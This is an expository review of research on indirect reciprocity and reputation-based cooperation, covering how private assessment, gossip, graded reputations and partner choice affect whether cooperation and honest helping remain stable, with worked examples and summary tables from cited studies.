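*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. The second measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Participants who cooperated this way seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy.

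These findings are less secure than they first appeared. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one central test from each of 26 online studies, 14 of which replicated. Their repeat of the test from Jordan and colleagues used a sample of 1,826 instead of 735 and found no significant effect in the original direction. This single failure does not refute the other results, but it leaves the experimental evidence for this kind of signalling weak.

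If the original results hold, and people calculate less when others observe their decisions, then not calculating is partly a performance. A hypocrite could learn to stop for a stranded car in front of a crowd without first checking who is watching. Not calculating remains a useful signal only if it is hard to fake.

### How a private gift can earn credit

Public help is poor evidence of how a donor behaves in private. Suppose a community has equal numbers of honest donors, hypocrites and defectors. A neighbour who sees someone help a good recipient in public can rule out a defector, but the donor is still as likely to be a hypocrite as an honest person. If the neighbour sees the same act in private, the donor must be honest, barring mistakes. *Cooperating to show that you care* states the general principle that a signal is honest if sending it is worthwhile for sincere people but not for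 others. Helping in public is worthwhile for both honest donors and hypocrites, so it cannot distinguish them.

Observers therefore have good reason to give less moral credit for visible help, and the adults' choices in the study by Kishimoto and colleagues suggest they do. Hoffman and colleagues cite a consistent result from a laboratory experiment by Lin and Ong, in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could repay them.

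How much credit people lose for helping visibly may depend on whom they help. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) points out that help between people who are close is often naturally visible, such as bringing soup to a sick friend. Observers may see this as an attempt to strengthen the relationship instead of the helper's reputation, so they may judge public help to family less harshly than public help to strangers. The paper also distinguishes letting the recipient know who helped from announcing it on social media. Earlier work by Freitas and colleagues found that people think helpers who reveal themselves to the recipient are more interested in starting a relationship than anonymous helpers.

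A private gift can earn this extra credit only if somebody finds out about it. If observers discover a fraction q of private gifts, a discovered gift must earn 1/q times as much credit as a public one to bring the donor the same expected return. That is five times as much if they discover one in five, and 20 times if they discover one in 20. A smaller return is still worthwhile if it covers the cost of the gift, but when discovery is very rare, no plausible amount of credit is enough to do that.

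Donors can tell people about their gifts instead of waiting for someone to discover them. *Children are eager to take credit for prosocial acts* (Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello, 2023) reports experiments in which four-year-olds told their partners about helpful things they had done, and did so sooner when the act had required a sacrifice. But people can lie about their own generosity, as the five-year-olds did about their stickers. A donor who announces a secret gift also shows an interest in getting credit, which the secrecy had seemed to rule out. A report from someone else, such as a witness or the recipient, is more convincing.

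## When only some people observe and opinions diverge

All the thresholds so far assume that the neighbours share one opinion of each person. Under that assumption, if anybody sees Bob drive past a stranded car at night, everybody hears about it, and otherwise no opinion changes. But if a witness keeps quiet, the witness thinks badly of Bob while everybody else still thinks well of him. This is private assessment, in which each person forms an opinion separately.

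Private assessment is different from a private interaction. An interaction is private if people are unlikely to see it, even if they hear about it later. A single witness to a refusal at night can tell the whole village. Neighbours who all watch the same rescue on market day can still judge it differently. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) lists three reasons why opinions differ: people see different acts, make separate mistakes, and judge by different rules.

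### How one disagreement leads to another

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie think well of one another and all use Stern Judging, so they approve only of helping good people and refusing to help bad ones. Bob then fails to help a stranded neighbour who has a good reputation. Alice sees this but Charlie does not, so Alice now thinks Bob is bad while Charlie still thinks he is good.

A week later Bob's car is in the ditch. Alice thinks Bob is bad, so she drives past, as her rule requires. Charlie sees her and, because he thinks Bob is good, judges her bad and will refuse her when she next needs help. Anyone who still thinks Alice is good will then judge Charlie bad, even though everyone has followed the same rule correctly since Bob's original refusal.

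If Alice had helped Bob, Charlie would have approved, but anyone else who had seen Bob's refusal would have called her bad. Under Stern Judging, people who disagree about a recipient always disagree about the donor too, unless one of them makes a mistake. Under Simple Standing, observers approve of help whatever they think of the recipient, so everyone would agree that Alice was good if she helped Bob.

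A short calculation shows how far disagreement spreads under Stern Judging even if everybody watches every act. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen person, and let μ again be the rate of labelling errors. Exactly one of the two errs with probability u = 2μ(1 − μ), which turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. After the next act, the chance that they disagree about the donor is

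d(1 − u) + (1 − d)u.

This is larger than d whenever d is below one half. Disagreement therefore grows, however rare mistakes are, until half of all pairs of opinions conflict and an opinion is no more informative than a coin toss. With an error rate of 2%, a quarter of pairs conflict by the time each person has acted as a donor about nine times.

### How the leading eight fare

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all of the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In each round of their simulations, a random donor met a random recipient. Each other player had a 90% chance of seeing the act, and each player who learned of it had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help. Players then updated their opinion of the donor, using their own opinions of the people involved.

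One set of simulations fixed the population at 30 followers of one of the eight rules, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 unconditional defectors. In another, the benefit of help was five times its cost, and 50 players could switch between these three strategies by copying successful players or, rarely, at random. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) reprints the study with the averages in this table. Researchers number the eight rules L1 to L8, and three of the rules have no common name.

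| Rule | Verdict on a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient | Followers call each other good | Followers call defectors good | Share of the population over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
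| L7, Staying | bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, Judging | bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern Judging did very well in the contests between tribes, but its followers could no longer tell one another from defectors. They came to consider everybody bad and helped nobody, so in effect they defected too.

The second column explains much of the last one. Under L3 to L6, a defector can earn a good label by refusing another defector. This happens more often when there are more defectors, so followers of these rules can almost never displace an established population of defectors.

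Consistent Standing did best, but a population of its followers was not very cooperative. Even when everybody saw every act, players donated less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%. Hilbe and colleagues traced this to slow recovery from disagreements. They started with a population in which everyone thought well of everyone, except that one player thought badly of one other, and allowed no further mistakes. Followers of Consistent Standing always returned to full agreement, but so slowly that new disagreements would have arisen in the meantime if mistakes had continued. Under L4, Stern Judging, Staying and Judging, the population could instead split permanently into two groups that thought badly of each other.

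### Stability when everybody watches

These simulations measure how often a strategy takes over a small population, a harder test than resisting rare invaders once it is common. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) analyses the easier test mathematically for a large population. In its model, everybody watches every act but makes separate mistakes in judging it. All players discriminate, and they differ only in which of the 16 second-order rules they use to judge. A rule is stable if none of the other 15 can invade.

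Simple Standing is stable if the benefit-to-cost ratio lies between two limits. With an error rate of 10%, it is stable at a ratio of 3, but image scoring invades at 1.1 or below, and players who call everybody good invade at 20 or above. As errors become rarer, the range widens and donors help almost every time. Stern Judging is never stable because its followers call half of their own kind and half of all defectors good, so defectors get as much help as anyone else without giving any. Shunning is stable in a narrow range, but almost nobody helps there.

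This is because, as Alice's case illustrates, observers under Simple Standing agree again about a donor who helps, even if they disagree about the recipient. When mistakes are rare, most acts are helpful, so disagreements usually disappear quickly.

The upper limit depends on which rival strategies the analysis includes. In this model, players who try to call everybody good still mistakenly label some people bad and refuse to help them. Observers blame them for these refusals, which removes most of the advantage of leniency. With an error rate of 2%, the upper limit calculated from the model's assumptions is about 13.7 against these players, but only about 2 against players who always help. The lower figure is more relevant, since someone who has given up judging can help everybody without forming any opinions.

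It also helps explain why Simple Standing did so badly in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, where the ratio was 5. Unconditional helpers could spread among its followers, and defectors could then exploit the helpers.

### From one observer per act to full agreement

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show that these conflicting results depend on how closely opinions agree. They use g for the share of all opinions that are good, which is also the share of donations that take place if everybody discriminates. The agreement rate, a, is the chance that Alice thinks well of Bob given that Charlie does. It is 1 if everybody shares one opinion, and it equals g if opinions are statistically independent, because Charlie's opinion then doesn't help predict Alice's.

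When each act has only one observer, people form their opinions independently. Alice and Charlie, for example, judge Bob by different acts. Suppose Alice meets Bob while Charlie is watching. Her reputation with Charlie depends on what he thinks of Bob, but she cannot infer that from her own opinion. Helping therefore brings her the same average return whether she thinks Bob is good or bad, so she does best to help everybody or nobody, as under image scoring.

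Murase and Hilbe prove that when opinions are independent, no cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable, however many grades of reputation people use and however complicated their rules are. At best, a cooperative strategy can be neutral, meaning that its rivals earn the same payoff. To other players, a discriminator looks just like someone who helps at random equally often. These random helpers are therefore treated the same and earn the same payoff, so they can spread by chance.

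The proof covers a population that follows one strategy and faces one kind of rival at a time. It does not show whether a mixture of strategies could last. Earlier studies found that unconditional helpers and followers of Simple Standing can coexist and keep defectors out, but nobody has shown that such a mixture resists a wider range of rivals.

The proof does not contradict the stability of Simple Standing in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, because opinions there are not independent. Everyone watches the same acts, so observers usually agree. With an error rate of 2%, the agreement rate under Simple Standing is about 98%. For any agreement rate, Murase and Hilbe find that discriminating under Simple Standing requires

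b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)a],

together with an upper limit that keeps unconditional helpers out and disappears when a is 1. Stern Judging has no upper limit but needs

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(2a − 1)],

which is impossible unless a exceeds one half. With full agreement, both lower limits become the 1/(1 − 2μ) that holds for shared opinions. The table applies these conditions to an error rate of 2%.

| Who learns of an act | Simple Standing: donations that take place | Simple Standing: stable b/c | Stern Judging: donations that take place | Stern Judging: stable b/c |
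|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 87.5% | none | 50% | none |
| Everybody, judging separately | 96% | 1.06 to 2.0 | 50% | none |
| Everybody, with one shared opinion | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | above 1.04 |

Simple Standing can produce a lot of help without being stable. With one observer per act, seven of every eight possible donations still take place, but players who always help or never help do at least as well as the discriminators.

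### Why missed observations now do harm

The observation rate cancels out only when people share their opinions. When opinions are separate, an act that only some people see leaves them with different labels. If each neighbour has a 90% chance of seeing an act, two neighbours both see 82% of the acts that at least one of them sees. At 20%, they both see only 11%, so their opinions rest on largely different evidence. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) also describes reputations as becoming uncorrelated and incoherent when too few people observe each interaction.

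Murase and Hilbe simulated the effect of less frequent observation on a compromise between Simple Standing and Stern Judging, under which observers approve of helping a bad recipient half of the time. This rule avoids both the confusion of Stern Judging and the leniency that lets unconditional helpers invade Simple Standing. When everybody watched, the rule was stable over a wide range of benefit-to-cost ratios. The range narrowed as observation became less frequent and vanished as the observation rate approached zero.

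*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) reaches a milder conclusion. In its model, reputations and amounts of help vary continuously, and missed observations mainly affect how quickly opinions settle. But the model includes only rivals who behave almost like everyone else. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that this excludes the most dangerous case, a direct invasion by people who never help.

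### Graded reputations

One remedy is to make opinions less sensitive to a single act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) repeated the simulations of the leading eight with scores from −5 to +5 instead of the labels good and bad. An observer raises the donor's score by one if they approve of the act and lowers it by one if they disapprove. People with a score of zero or more count as good.

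If Charlie has given Alice a score of 5 and sees her refuse to help Bob, he lowers her score to 4 but still helps her. Their disagreement about Bob therefore does not lead them to refuse each other. But people who refuse everyone soon have scores far below zero.

At the same error and observation rates as before, L1, Consistent Standing and Staying each made up more than 80% of the population over time, and almost 90% of donations took place. Cooperation under these rules stayed above 80% when the error rate doubled to 10%. Judging also recovered, to almost 70% of the population. L3 to L6 still failed, because graded scores do not stop a defector from earning credit by refusing other defectors. Schmid and colleagues therefore require, in addition to the conditions that define the leading eight, that observers not approve when a bad person refuses another bad person.

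Cooperation peaked at an intermediate number of grades. A wide scale protects good people from mistakes, but it also delays the recognition of defectors. Consistent Standing's share of the population initially fell as grades were added, from 89% with two grades to 46% with three.

Graded scores helped in these simulations partly because 90% of players saw each act. Murase and Hilbe proved that graded scores cannot make cooperation stable if each act has a single observer, however many grades there are. The strategies using graded scores in the simulations also competed only against the two unconditional strategies.

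Forgiving people at random works well under direct reciprocity, where one partner's forgiveness can end a feud. Schmid reports in the thesis that it fails for the leading eight, because an individual act of generosity creates a new disagreement between those who forgive and those who do not.

### Gossip

People can also align their opinions by talking. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model of this by Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin, published in 2024. Each player first judges every other player from one randomly chosen act, so opinions start out independent. A period of gossip follows, in which a random player repeatedly adopts another player's opinion of some third person. If τ measures the length of this period, the agreement rate afterwards satisfies

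1 − a = (1 − g)e^(−τ).

Gossip works in this model because it lets Alice predict what Charlie thinks of Bob. If both wrongly believe that Bob is bad, Alice's refusal to help him still looks justified to Charlie. Gossip does not make opinions more accurate, since it leaves the average opinion of each person unchanged and spreads mistakes as readily as facts.

With enough gossip, even Stern Judging becomes stable. For a benefit five times the cost and an error rate of 2%, the formula of Kawakatsu and colleagues gives a minimum τ of about 0.11. In a group of 100, this means that people pass on each opinion almost six times between rounds of observation. At this minimum, only 56% of donations take place. To reach 90%, people would have to pass on each opinion about 39 times.

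These numbers grow in proportion to the size of the group, because players copy one random acquaintance at a time. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits how large a cooperative group can be. If everybody consulted the same noticeboard or rating site, they would reach the same agreement with one visit each. The model also assumes that people pass on their opinions honestly, although a recipient may have reasons to lie.

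### Judging from several observations

Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people could reach agreement without talking, by basing each opinion on several observations and tolerating an occasional bad act. In a simple version, everyone uses Stern Judging. Each observer looks at two acts by each person that no other observer sees, and calls the person bad only if both acts look bad.

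With an error rate of 2%, more than 99.9% of opinions among followers of this rule are good when they look at two acts, compared with 50% when they look at one. A mistake or disagreement about one act has no effect unless the other act also looks bad, so it seldom leads to further disagreements. Unconditional defectors almost always fail both checks, so observers call them good only about 4% of the time.

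However, observers who forgive one mistake also forgive one selfish refusal. If the benefit of a donation is five times its cost, a donor in this population does best by refusing about 9% of recipients at random. The rule keeps out people who never help, but not people who help slightly less often than everyone else.

### Donors who know when others are watching

None of these models includes both differing opinions and donors who can tell public occasions from private ones. Ohtsuki and colleagues model public and private games but assume shared opinions. Two more recent studies of imperfect information, *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* and Glynatsi and colleagues' work on exact stability conditions, also assume shared opinions. The models with differing opinions have only one kind of game.

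A rough calculation suggests that combining partial observation with diverging opinions would favour hypocrites. Suppose that half of all games are public, that each neighbour has a one-in-five chance of seeing a private act, and that the benefit of help is four times its cost. If opinions were shared, the honest strategy would be stable, because the benefit-to-cost ratio would only have to exceed 3. A good reputation with everybody is worth about 6.7 times the cost of helping.

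Bob refuses to help someone at night, and a fifth of the neighbours see it, including Alice. On market day she finds Bob in the ditch. Refusing him would save her the cost of helping, but under Simple Standing she would lose the good opinion of every onlooker who still thinks well of him. She gains by refusing only if more than 85% of the onlookers share her view of Bob. At night, when fewer people would see her refuse, the threshold is 25%. Only about 20% share her view, so Alice and every other witness do best to help Bob both on market day and at night, and he loses no help because of his refusal.

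If the neighbours first talk until they all agree, Bob has a one-in-five chance of ending up with a bad reputation among all of them. The average opinion of him is no worse than before, but if they agree that he is bad, everybody can refuse him without blame. Murase and Hilbe point to a similar result by Dalkiran and colleagues, in which people can punish an offence only if the offence is close to common knowledge. Private help may therefore last only if those who see a refusal also know that others have heard about it.

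## Choosing partners by reputation

Alice saw Bob refuse to help someone at night. If she refuses to help him on market day, onlookers who didn't see his refusal will think worse of her. She has this problem only because the model pairs her with Bob and makes her decide while others watch. If she could choose whom to help, she could help someone else without being seen to refuse anyone.

In the models so far, a donor meets a random recipient and either helps or refuses. The donor can withhold help from a defector only by refusing openly, and observers then judge the refusal. In models with optional games, players still meet at random but play only if both agree. A farmer who turns down a neighbour's offer to share the harvest work gives nothing and gets nothing, and no one in these models blames him for declining. With partner choice, people can also search a whole group for the partner they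 want. They can choose this way when they lend a tractor or go into business, but not when they come across a car in a ditch.

### Choosing whom to help

Roberts reasoned that donors who can choose their recipients escape the scoring dilemma, because they need not refuse defectors if the group contains at least one other cooperator. He tested this by simulating 100 islands, each with one group of 100 individuals. Everyone started each generation with a score of 0, which became 1 after a donation and −1 after a refusal, so only the last act counted. The four strategies were to help anybody, to help anyone whose last act was not a refusal, to help only those whose last act was a donation, and to never help. The benefit was only twice the cost, and each pair met once per generation on average. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring. Nine in ten offspring came from parents on the same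 island, and one in a hundred mutated to a random strategy.

With random pairing, the donor faced one recipient drawn from the group. With choice, the donor could reject candidates until one with a score of 1 came up. A donor who had sampled roughly the whole group without finding one was paired with the last candidate, and then helped or refused as its strategy prescribed. The table gives the share of moves that were donations, averaged over 10,000 generations.

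| Simulation | Donations |
|---|---|
| Image scoring, random pairing | 52% |
| Image scoring, choice | 96% |
| Standing, random pairing | 85% |
| Standing, choice | 96% |
| Image scoring, choice, groups of 10 | 95% |
| Image scoring, choice, groups of 4 | 71% |

With random pairing, the population cycled between cooperation and defection, and people who received help had an average score of −0.13, so donors hardly discriminated. When donors could choose whom to help, the average was 0.92. Standing, under which observers excuse refusals to help defectors, greatly improved cooperation with random pairing but made no difference when donors could choose. Cooperators with a choice rarely have to refuse, so observers don't need to know why someone refused.

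Choosing partners also helps when people do not know each other's reputations. With random pairing, a donor who knows one person in five often meets a stranger, and a defector benefits whenever donors help strangers. In a group of 100, however, that donor knows about 20 people. If the donor chooses one with a good reputation, a defector gains nothing from being a stranger. Roberts makes this point about the condition that the chance of recognising a recipient must exceed c/b. Donors who choose can deal with the people they know best, so how well people know each other on average matters less.

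Cooperation evolved even when every player started as an unconditional defector. Two cooperators on an island of 98 defectors can find each other once each has made a donation. They then help each other repeatedly, each receiving 2 for every 1 given up, while the defectors receive almost nothing. A single cooperator loses, but mutation and migration soon put two on the same island.

### Why donors would bother to choose

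These simulations let all players except defectors choose their partners, but it is less clear why individuals would do so. Under image scoring, a donation earns the same score whoever receives it, so someone willing to help anybody gains nothing by searching for a cooperator. Only discriminators gain, because finding a cooperator means they don't have to refuse to help, which would lower their scores.

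When Roberts let choosiness evolve separately from the decision to help, about half of the population was choosy. Random mutation alone would produce the same share, so selection on choosiness was probably weak. Cooperation was still high at 88%, but defectors occasionally invaded. Across ten simulations, cooperation was higher where choosy cooperators were more common, but the frequency of cooperators who accepted random partners made no difference. Choosiness therefore seems to benefit the group more clearly than the chooser.

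In a further set of simulations, each candidate a donor rejected reduced the donor's chance of playing at all. When each rejection halved that chance, 43% of players were choosy and cooperation fell to 80%. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth of its previous value, 37% were choosy and cooperation fell to 72%. Even then, when rejecting a single candidate usually meant losing the turn, there was more cooperation than under random pairing without choice.

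Some people cannot help even if they want to, perhaps because they are ill or poor. When partners are paired at random, their presence makes image scoring more stable, because discriminators always have someone to refuse and so do not lose ground to unconditional helpers. When donors could choose their partners, making a tenth of the population unable to help lowered cooperation to 81%. Roberts attributes the fall to these people's own failure to help, since partner choice had already stopped discriminators from losing ground.

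### Games that either player can decline

Declining a game requires knowing only about the person who offers it, whereas choosing the best person in a group requires knowing about many people. Whan Ghang and Martin Nowak analysed the option to decline in a model published in 2015. According to *Suspiciousness and the option not to interact facilitates trustful cooperation* (Priklopil, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2017), Ghang and Nowak found that cooperation is an evolutionarily stable strategy in the donation game if the chance of knowing the other player's type exceeds c/b.

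The condition follows from a comparison of payoffs. Suppose that both players in a game can help each other, so two cooperators gain b − c each and a defector gains b from a cooperator. Cooperators accept every game unless they know that the other player is a defector, which they do with probability k. A rare defector then gets into a share 1 − k of the games offered, while a cooperator gets into nearly all of them. Cooperators do better if

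b − c > (1 − k)b,

which again gives b/c > 1/k.

The threshold is therefore the same as when discriminators refuse to help assigned recipients. In optional games, however, cooperators do not need observers to excuse their refusals, because declining a game leaves their reputation unchanged. Disagreement among observers also does not cause the harm it does when recipients are assigned. If Alice declines to play with Bob while Charlie still trusts him, Charlie has no action of Alice's to judge.

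### Defectors who lose partners gradually

This calculation fixes the chance of recognising a defector, but in practice that chance grows as the defector exploits more people. *Indirect Reciprocity with Optional Interactions and Private Information* (Olejarz, Ghang and Nowak, 2015) models this growth. Two players are offered a game, and each accepts unless they know that the other is a defector. When a defector exploits a cooperator, each other person has some probability of finding out. Anyone who finds out declines games with that defector from then on, so the defector has more difficulty finding people to exploit.

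Olejarz and colleagues derived the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for several versions of the model, and their results agreed with simulations in which each generation was a random sample weighted by payoff. They treated lives with a fixed number of rounds separately from lives of varying length. A simpler calculation illustrates the process for one rare defector in a large population of cooperators.

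Let r be the chance that any given person learns of an exploitation. After the first exploitation, a share 1 − r of possible partners still accept the defector's games, and after the second, (1 − r)² do. A cooperator who receives n offers in a lifetime earns n(b − c). The defector earns b in each accepted game, or Gb in total if the average number of accepted games is G. Cooperation is stable if n(b − c) exceeds Gb, that is, if

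b/c > n/(n − G).

Suppose a defector receives four offers, and half of the remaining partners learn of each exploitation. The first game always takes place, because the defector has not yet exploited anyone. The second takes place with probability 0.5. By the third round, the defector is equally likely to have exploited one person or two. A partner accepts with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.375. The same reasoning gives about 0.30 for the fourth round. The defector therefore gets about 2.17 games out of four, and b/c must exceed 4/(4 − 2.17), or about 2.2.

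| Offers in a lifetime | Partners lost after each exploitation | Games the defector gets | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 20% | about 11.5 | 1.3 |

Long lives favour cooperators because a defector's opportunities shrink with each exploitation. If each exploitation reduces them by 20%, a defector that receives five times as many offers exploits only about twice as many victims. The first exploitation always succeeds, however quickly news travels. The benefit-to-cost ratio must therefore exceed n/(n − 1) for n offers, or about 1.1 for ten offers and 2 for two, even if everybody hears of the exploitation at once.

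The calculation assumes that people never forget an exploitation, never take a defector back, and never spread false reports. A cooperator mistaken for a defector would permanently lose partners, and their refusal to play would leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

### How suspicion can start cooperation

Priklopil and colleagues call people "trustful" if they accept a game with a partner they know nothing about, and "suspicious" if they decline it. In their model, players meet at random, recognise the other's type with a fixed probability k, and decline any game they know would harm them. The game is a general prisoner's dilemma, in which the gain from defecting against a cooperator can differ from the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. The donation game is the special case in which this gain and loss are equal and two defectors earn the same as people who don't play.

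In the donation game, trustful cooperation is stable if k exceeds c/b, the same condition as before. The new result is that the population reaches it from any starting mix that contains all the strategies, even one made up almost entirely of defectors. Suppose the benefit is three times the cost and people recognise half of those they meet. Defectors earn nothing from one another. Suspicious cooperators decline to play defectors, so they earn nothing from them either, but they gain when two of them meet and recognise each other. They therefore slowly replace the defectors. Once most people are cooperators, accepting strangers becomes worthwhile, and trustful cooperators replace the suspicious ones.

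If people recognise only one in five of those they meet, k is below c/b and the final stage is unstable. In a population of trustful cooperators, each earns 2 per meeting, but a defector plays in four meetings out of five and averages 2.4 per meeting. So defectors spread, suspicious cooperators then displace them, trustful cooperators displace the suspicious ones, and the cycle starts again.

Suspicious cooperators gain little when they are rare in a population of defectors. If they make up 1% of the population and people recognise one in five of those they meet, a suspicious cooperator meets another in one of every hundred encounters, and both recognise each other in only 4% of those. The average gain is 0.0008 per meeting, which chance would easily outweigh in a small population.

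This result is also difficult to apply to reputation. A suspicious cooperator surrounded by defectors plays only with people already known to be cooperators. If people can be known only by their past games, the first suspicious cooperators have no good reputation and can never earn one. Priklopil and colleagues avoid this problem by letting players in their model also recognise a type by appearance or behaviour before a game. Where reputation comes only from past acts, somebody has to take the first risk, as Roberts's unconditional helpers do.

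The result also depends on what people get if they decline to play. When staying out is worse than a game between two defectors, a population of defectors is always stable, because suspicious cooperators earn less than the defectors around them. An example might be a harvest that fails completely if a farmer works alone but only partly if two lazy partners work together. Trustful cooperation can still last if the population starts with enough cooperators and k is above the threshold, which in the general game is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the whole gain.

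When staying out is better than mutual defection, defectors also have a reason to avoid each other. Trustful cooperators again take over if k is above the threshold. If k is very low, suspicious cooperators, trustful cooperators and trustful defectors coexist in stable proportions. Suspicious defectors always die out. The option to decline is therefore most useful for starting cooperation when people do at least as well alone as in a bad partnership.

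### Competing to be chosen

*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes indirect reciprocity from "reputation-based partner choice", in which people first build reputations by helping and then choose partners for a relationship that benefits both. A person can make a loss in the first stage and recover it in the second. Roberts first called this process "competitive altruism" in 1998, because people try to be more generous than their rivals.

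The theory assumes that people differ in their ability or willingness to help, that helpful acts reveal these differences, and that others can then choose whom to deal with. Roberts and colleagues contrast its predictions with those of indirect reciprocity.

| Question | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice for a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Is it costly to reward a helper? | Yes | No |
| What is the reward based on? | What the helper has done | What the helper is likely to do |
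| Must the help benefit someone? | Yes | No |
| Do people differ in quality or intentions? | Not assumed | Yes |
| Does help escalate? | No | Yes |

The first row shows why this form of cooperation may be easier to sustain. An employer who hires a reliable person gains from the choice, whereas a donor under indirect reciprocity gives up c to help someone with a good name and needs some other reason to do so. Help can also be unconditional when people choose partners by reputation. A rule of helping those who help others does not explain why people give to charities that have never given anything to anyone, but such a gift can show that the giver would be a good partner.

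If people help in order to reveal something about themselves, observers may reward a sacrifice that benefits nobody. Roberts and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed to a public project even though their contribution made no difference to whether it went ahead. Competition to be chosen as a partner can therefore increase giving without a corresponding increase in welfare.

They argue that partner choice is also the more realistic explanation of most reputation-building. In a large society with a changing population, people who will never meet again are unlikely to know each other's reputations, whereas people looking for a friend, spouse or colleague have good reason to learn about them. This is a fair objection to applying the donation game to whole cities, but a weaker one for villages and for websites that record every rating.

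### Experiments on competitive giving

In experiments on partner choice, participants usually first play a game in which they can be generous, and others then choose whom to play with next. Roberts and colleagues set three requirements for evidence: people must give more when potential partners can see it, generous people must be chosen more often, and those who invest and are chosen must end up better off.

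*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024) describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which two adults could each give any amount from nothing to ten dollars, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. A third person then joined one of the two, with chance deciding the pairing in some conditions. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) reports that this and similar studies found that people are more generous when an observer can choose a partner than when partners are fixed or random.

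Sylwester and Roberts obtained a similar result in 2010. Participants invested more in costly help when others could choose them as partners than when others could only observe them. Those who were chosen then played a "mutual aid game" with a new sum of money. Because observation alone can make people more generous, this comparison isolates the added effect of possibly being chosen. The other main result of the paper, *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*, was that cooperators benefited when people chose partners by reputation, which corresponds to the third requirement.

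The chance of being chosen as a partner does not always have an effect beyond that of being observed. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) tested whether people invest more in intervening on behalf of others when this could win them a partner. Investment did not differ significantly between participants who could only be observed and those who could also be chosen. The paper suggests that the reward may have been too uncertain. Being chosen led to a trust game in which the new partner could send no money, whereas participants in the two earlier experiments were sure of receiving new resources.

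If this explanation is correct, competition depends on how much people expect to gain from being chosen. It would be strong when a good partner is valuable and certain to cooperate, and weak when being chosen brings only the possibility of a good relationship. The paper describes the uncertain reward as perhaps more realistic.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Roberts and colleagues cite an analysis of online charity pages in which men responded to other men's large donations to attractive female fundraisers by donating large amounts themselves. Indirect reciprocity does not easily explain this response, since the men were matching rivals instead of rewarding people who had helped.

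### Why competition mainly raises visible giving

People compete to be chosen as partners by making donations that choosers hear about. Suppose each such donation raises the donor's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, and a partnership is worth 20 times what the donor gives up in one donation. A public donation then returns twice what the donor gives up. If choosers discover one in five private donations, a private donation returns, on average, only 0.4 times what the donor gives up.

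If the partnership becomes twice as valuable, perhaps because good partners are scarce, the return rises to 4 in public but only to 0.8 in private. People then have a stronger reason to give in public but still no reason to give in private. Private giving becomes worthwhile only when the partnership is worth more than 50 times the cost of an act. When it is worth between 10 and 50 times that cost, competition increases only public giving.

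Choosing partners by reputation could even reduce private giving. Someone with one free afternoon can spend it clearing the road in front of everyone or mending an absent neighbour's fence. Private giving takes five times as much time or money as public giving for the same expected gain in reputation, so a person competing for partners will use the public occasions first. The less time or money people have, the more likely public generosity is to replace private generosity instead of adding to it.

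Two things limit this tendency. When all the candidates give as much as possible in public, choosers cannot use public gifts to tell them apart, and may decide based on a single private gift they discover. Choosers may also discount generosity that looks strategic. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues call the prediction of ostentatious generosity simplistic, and they cite evidence that some people hide their good deeds or do not help in public at all.

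A chooser has reason to be especially careful when most of the relationship will be private. Business partners see each other's public generosity before they agree to work together, but afterwards they may depend on honest accounts that nobody else checks. People who choose partners by reputation assume that earlier help predicts later help, which is not true of hypocrites, who help only when others are watching. Competition that raises everybody's public giving makes hypocrites harder to identify, unless public generosity requires more than people who do not intend to cooperate are willing to give.

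### The likely effect on hypocrites

No published model appears to combine partner choice with donors who can tell public occasions from private ones, so the likely effect on hypocrites has to be inferred. One way to do this is to add the choice of recipient to the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, assuming that donors can always find someone they consider good and that observers use image scoring.

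Alice's problem then disappears. In her community, half of all games are public, each neighbour has a one-in-five chance of seeing a private act, and the benefit is four times the cost. If Bob refuses to help at night, a fifth of the neighbours see it and choose other recipients until they next see him help, which takes about 1.7 of his turns as a donor. Bob loses 0.2 × 4 × 1.7, or about 1.3 times the cost of helping, which is more than he saved by refusing. Witnesses can avoid him without convincing anyone else. The honesty threshold is again 3, as it would be if everyone shared one opinion and donors met random recipients.

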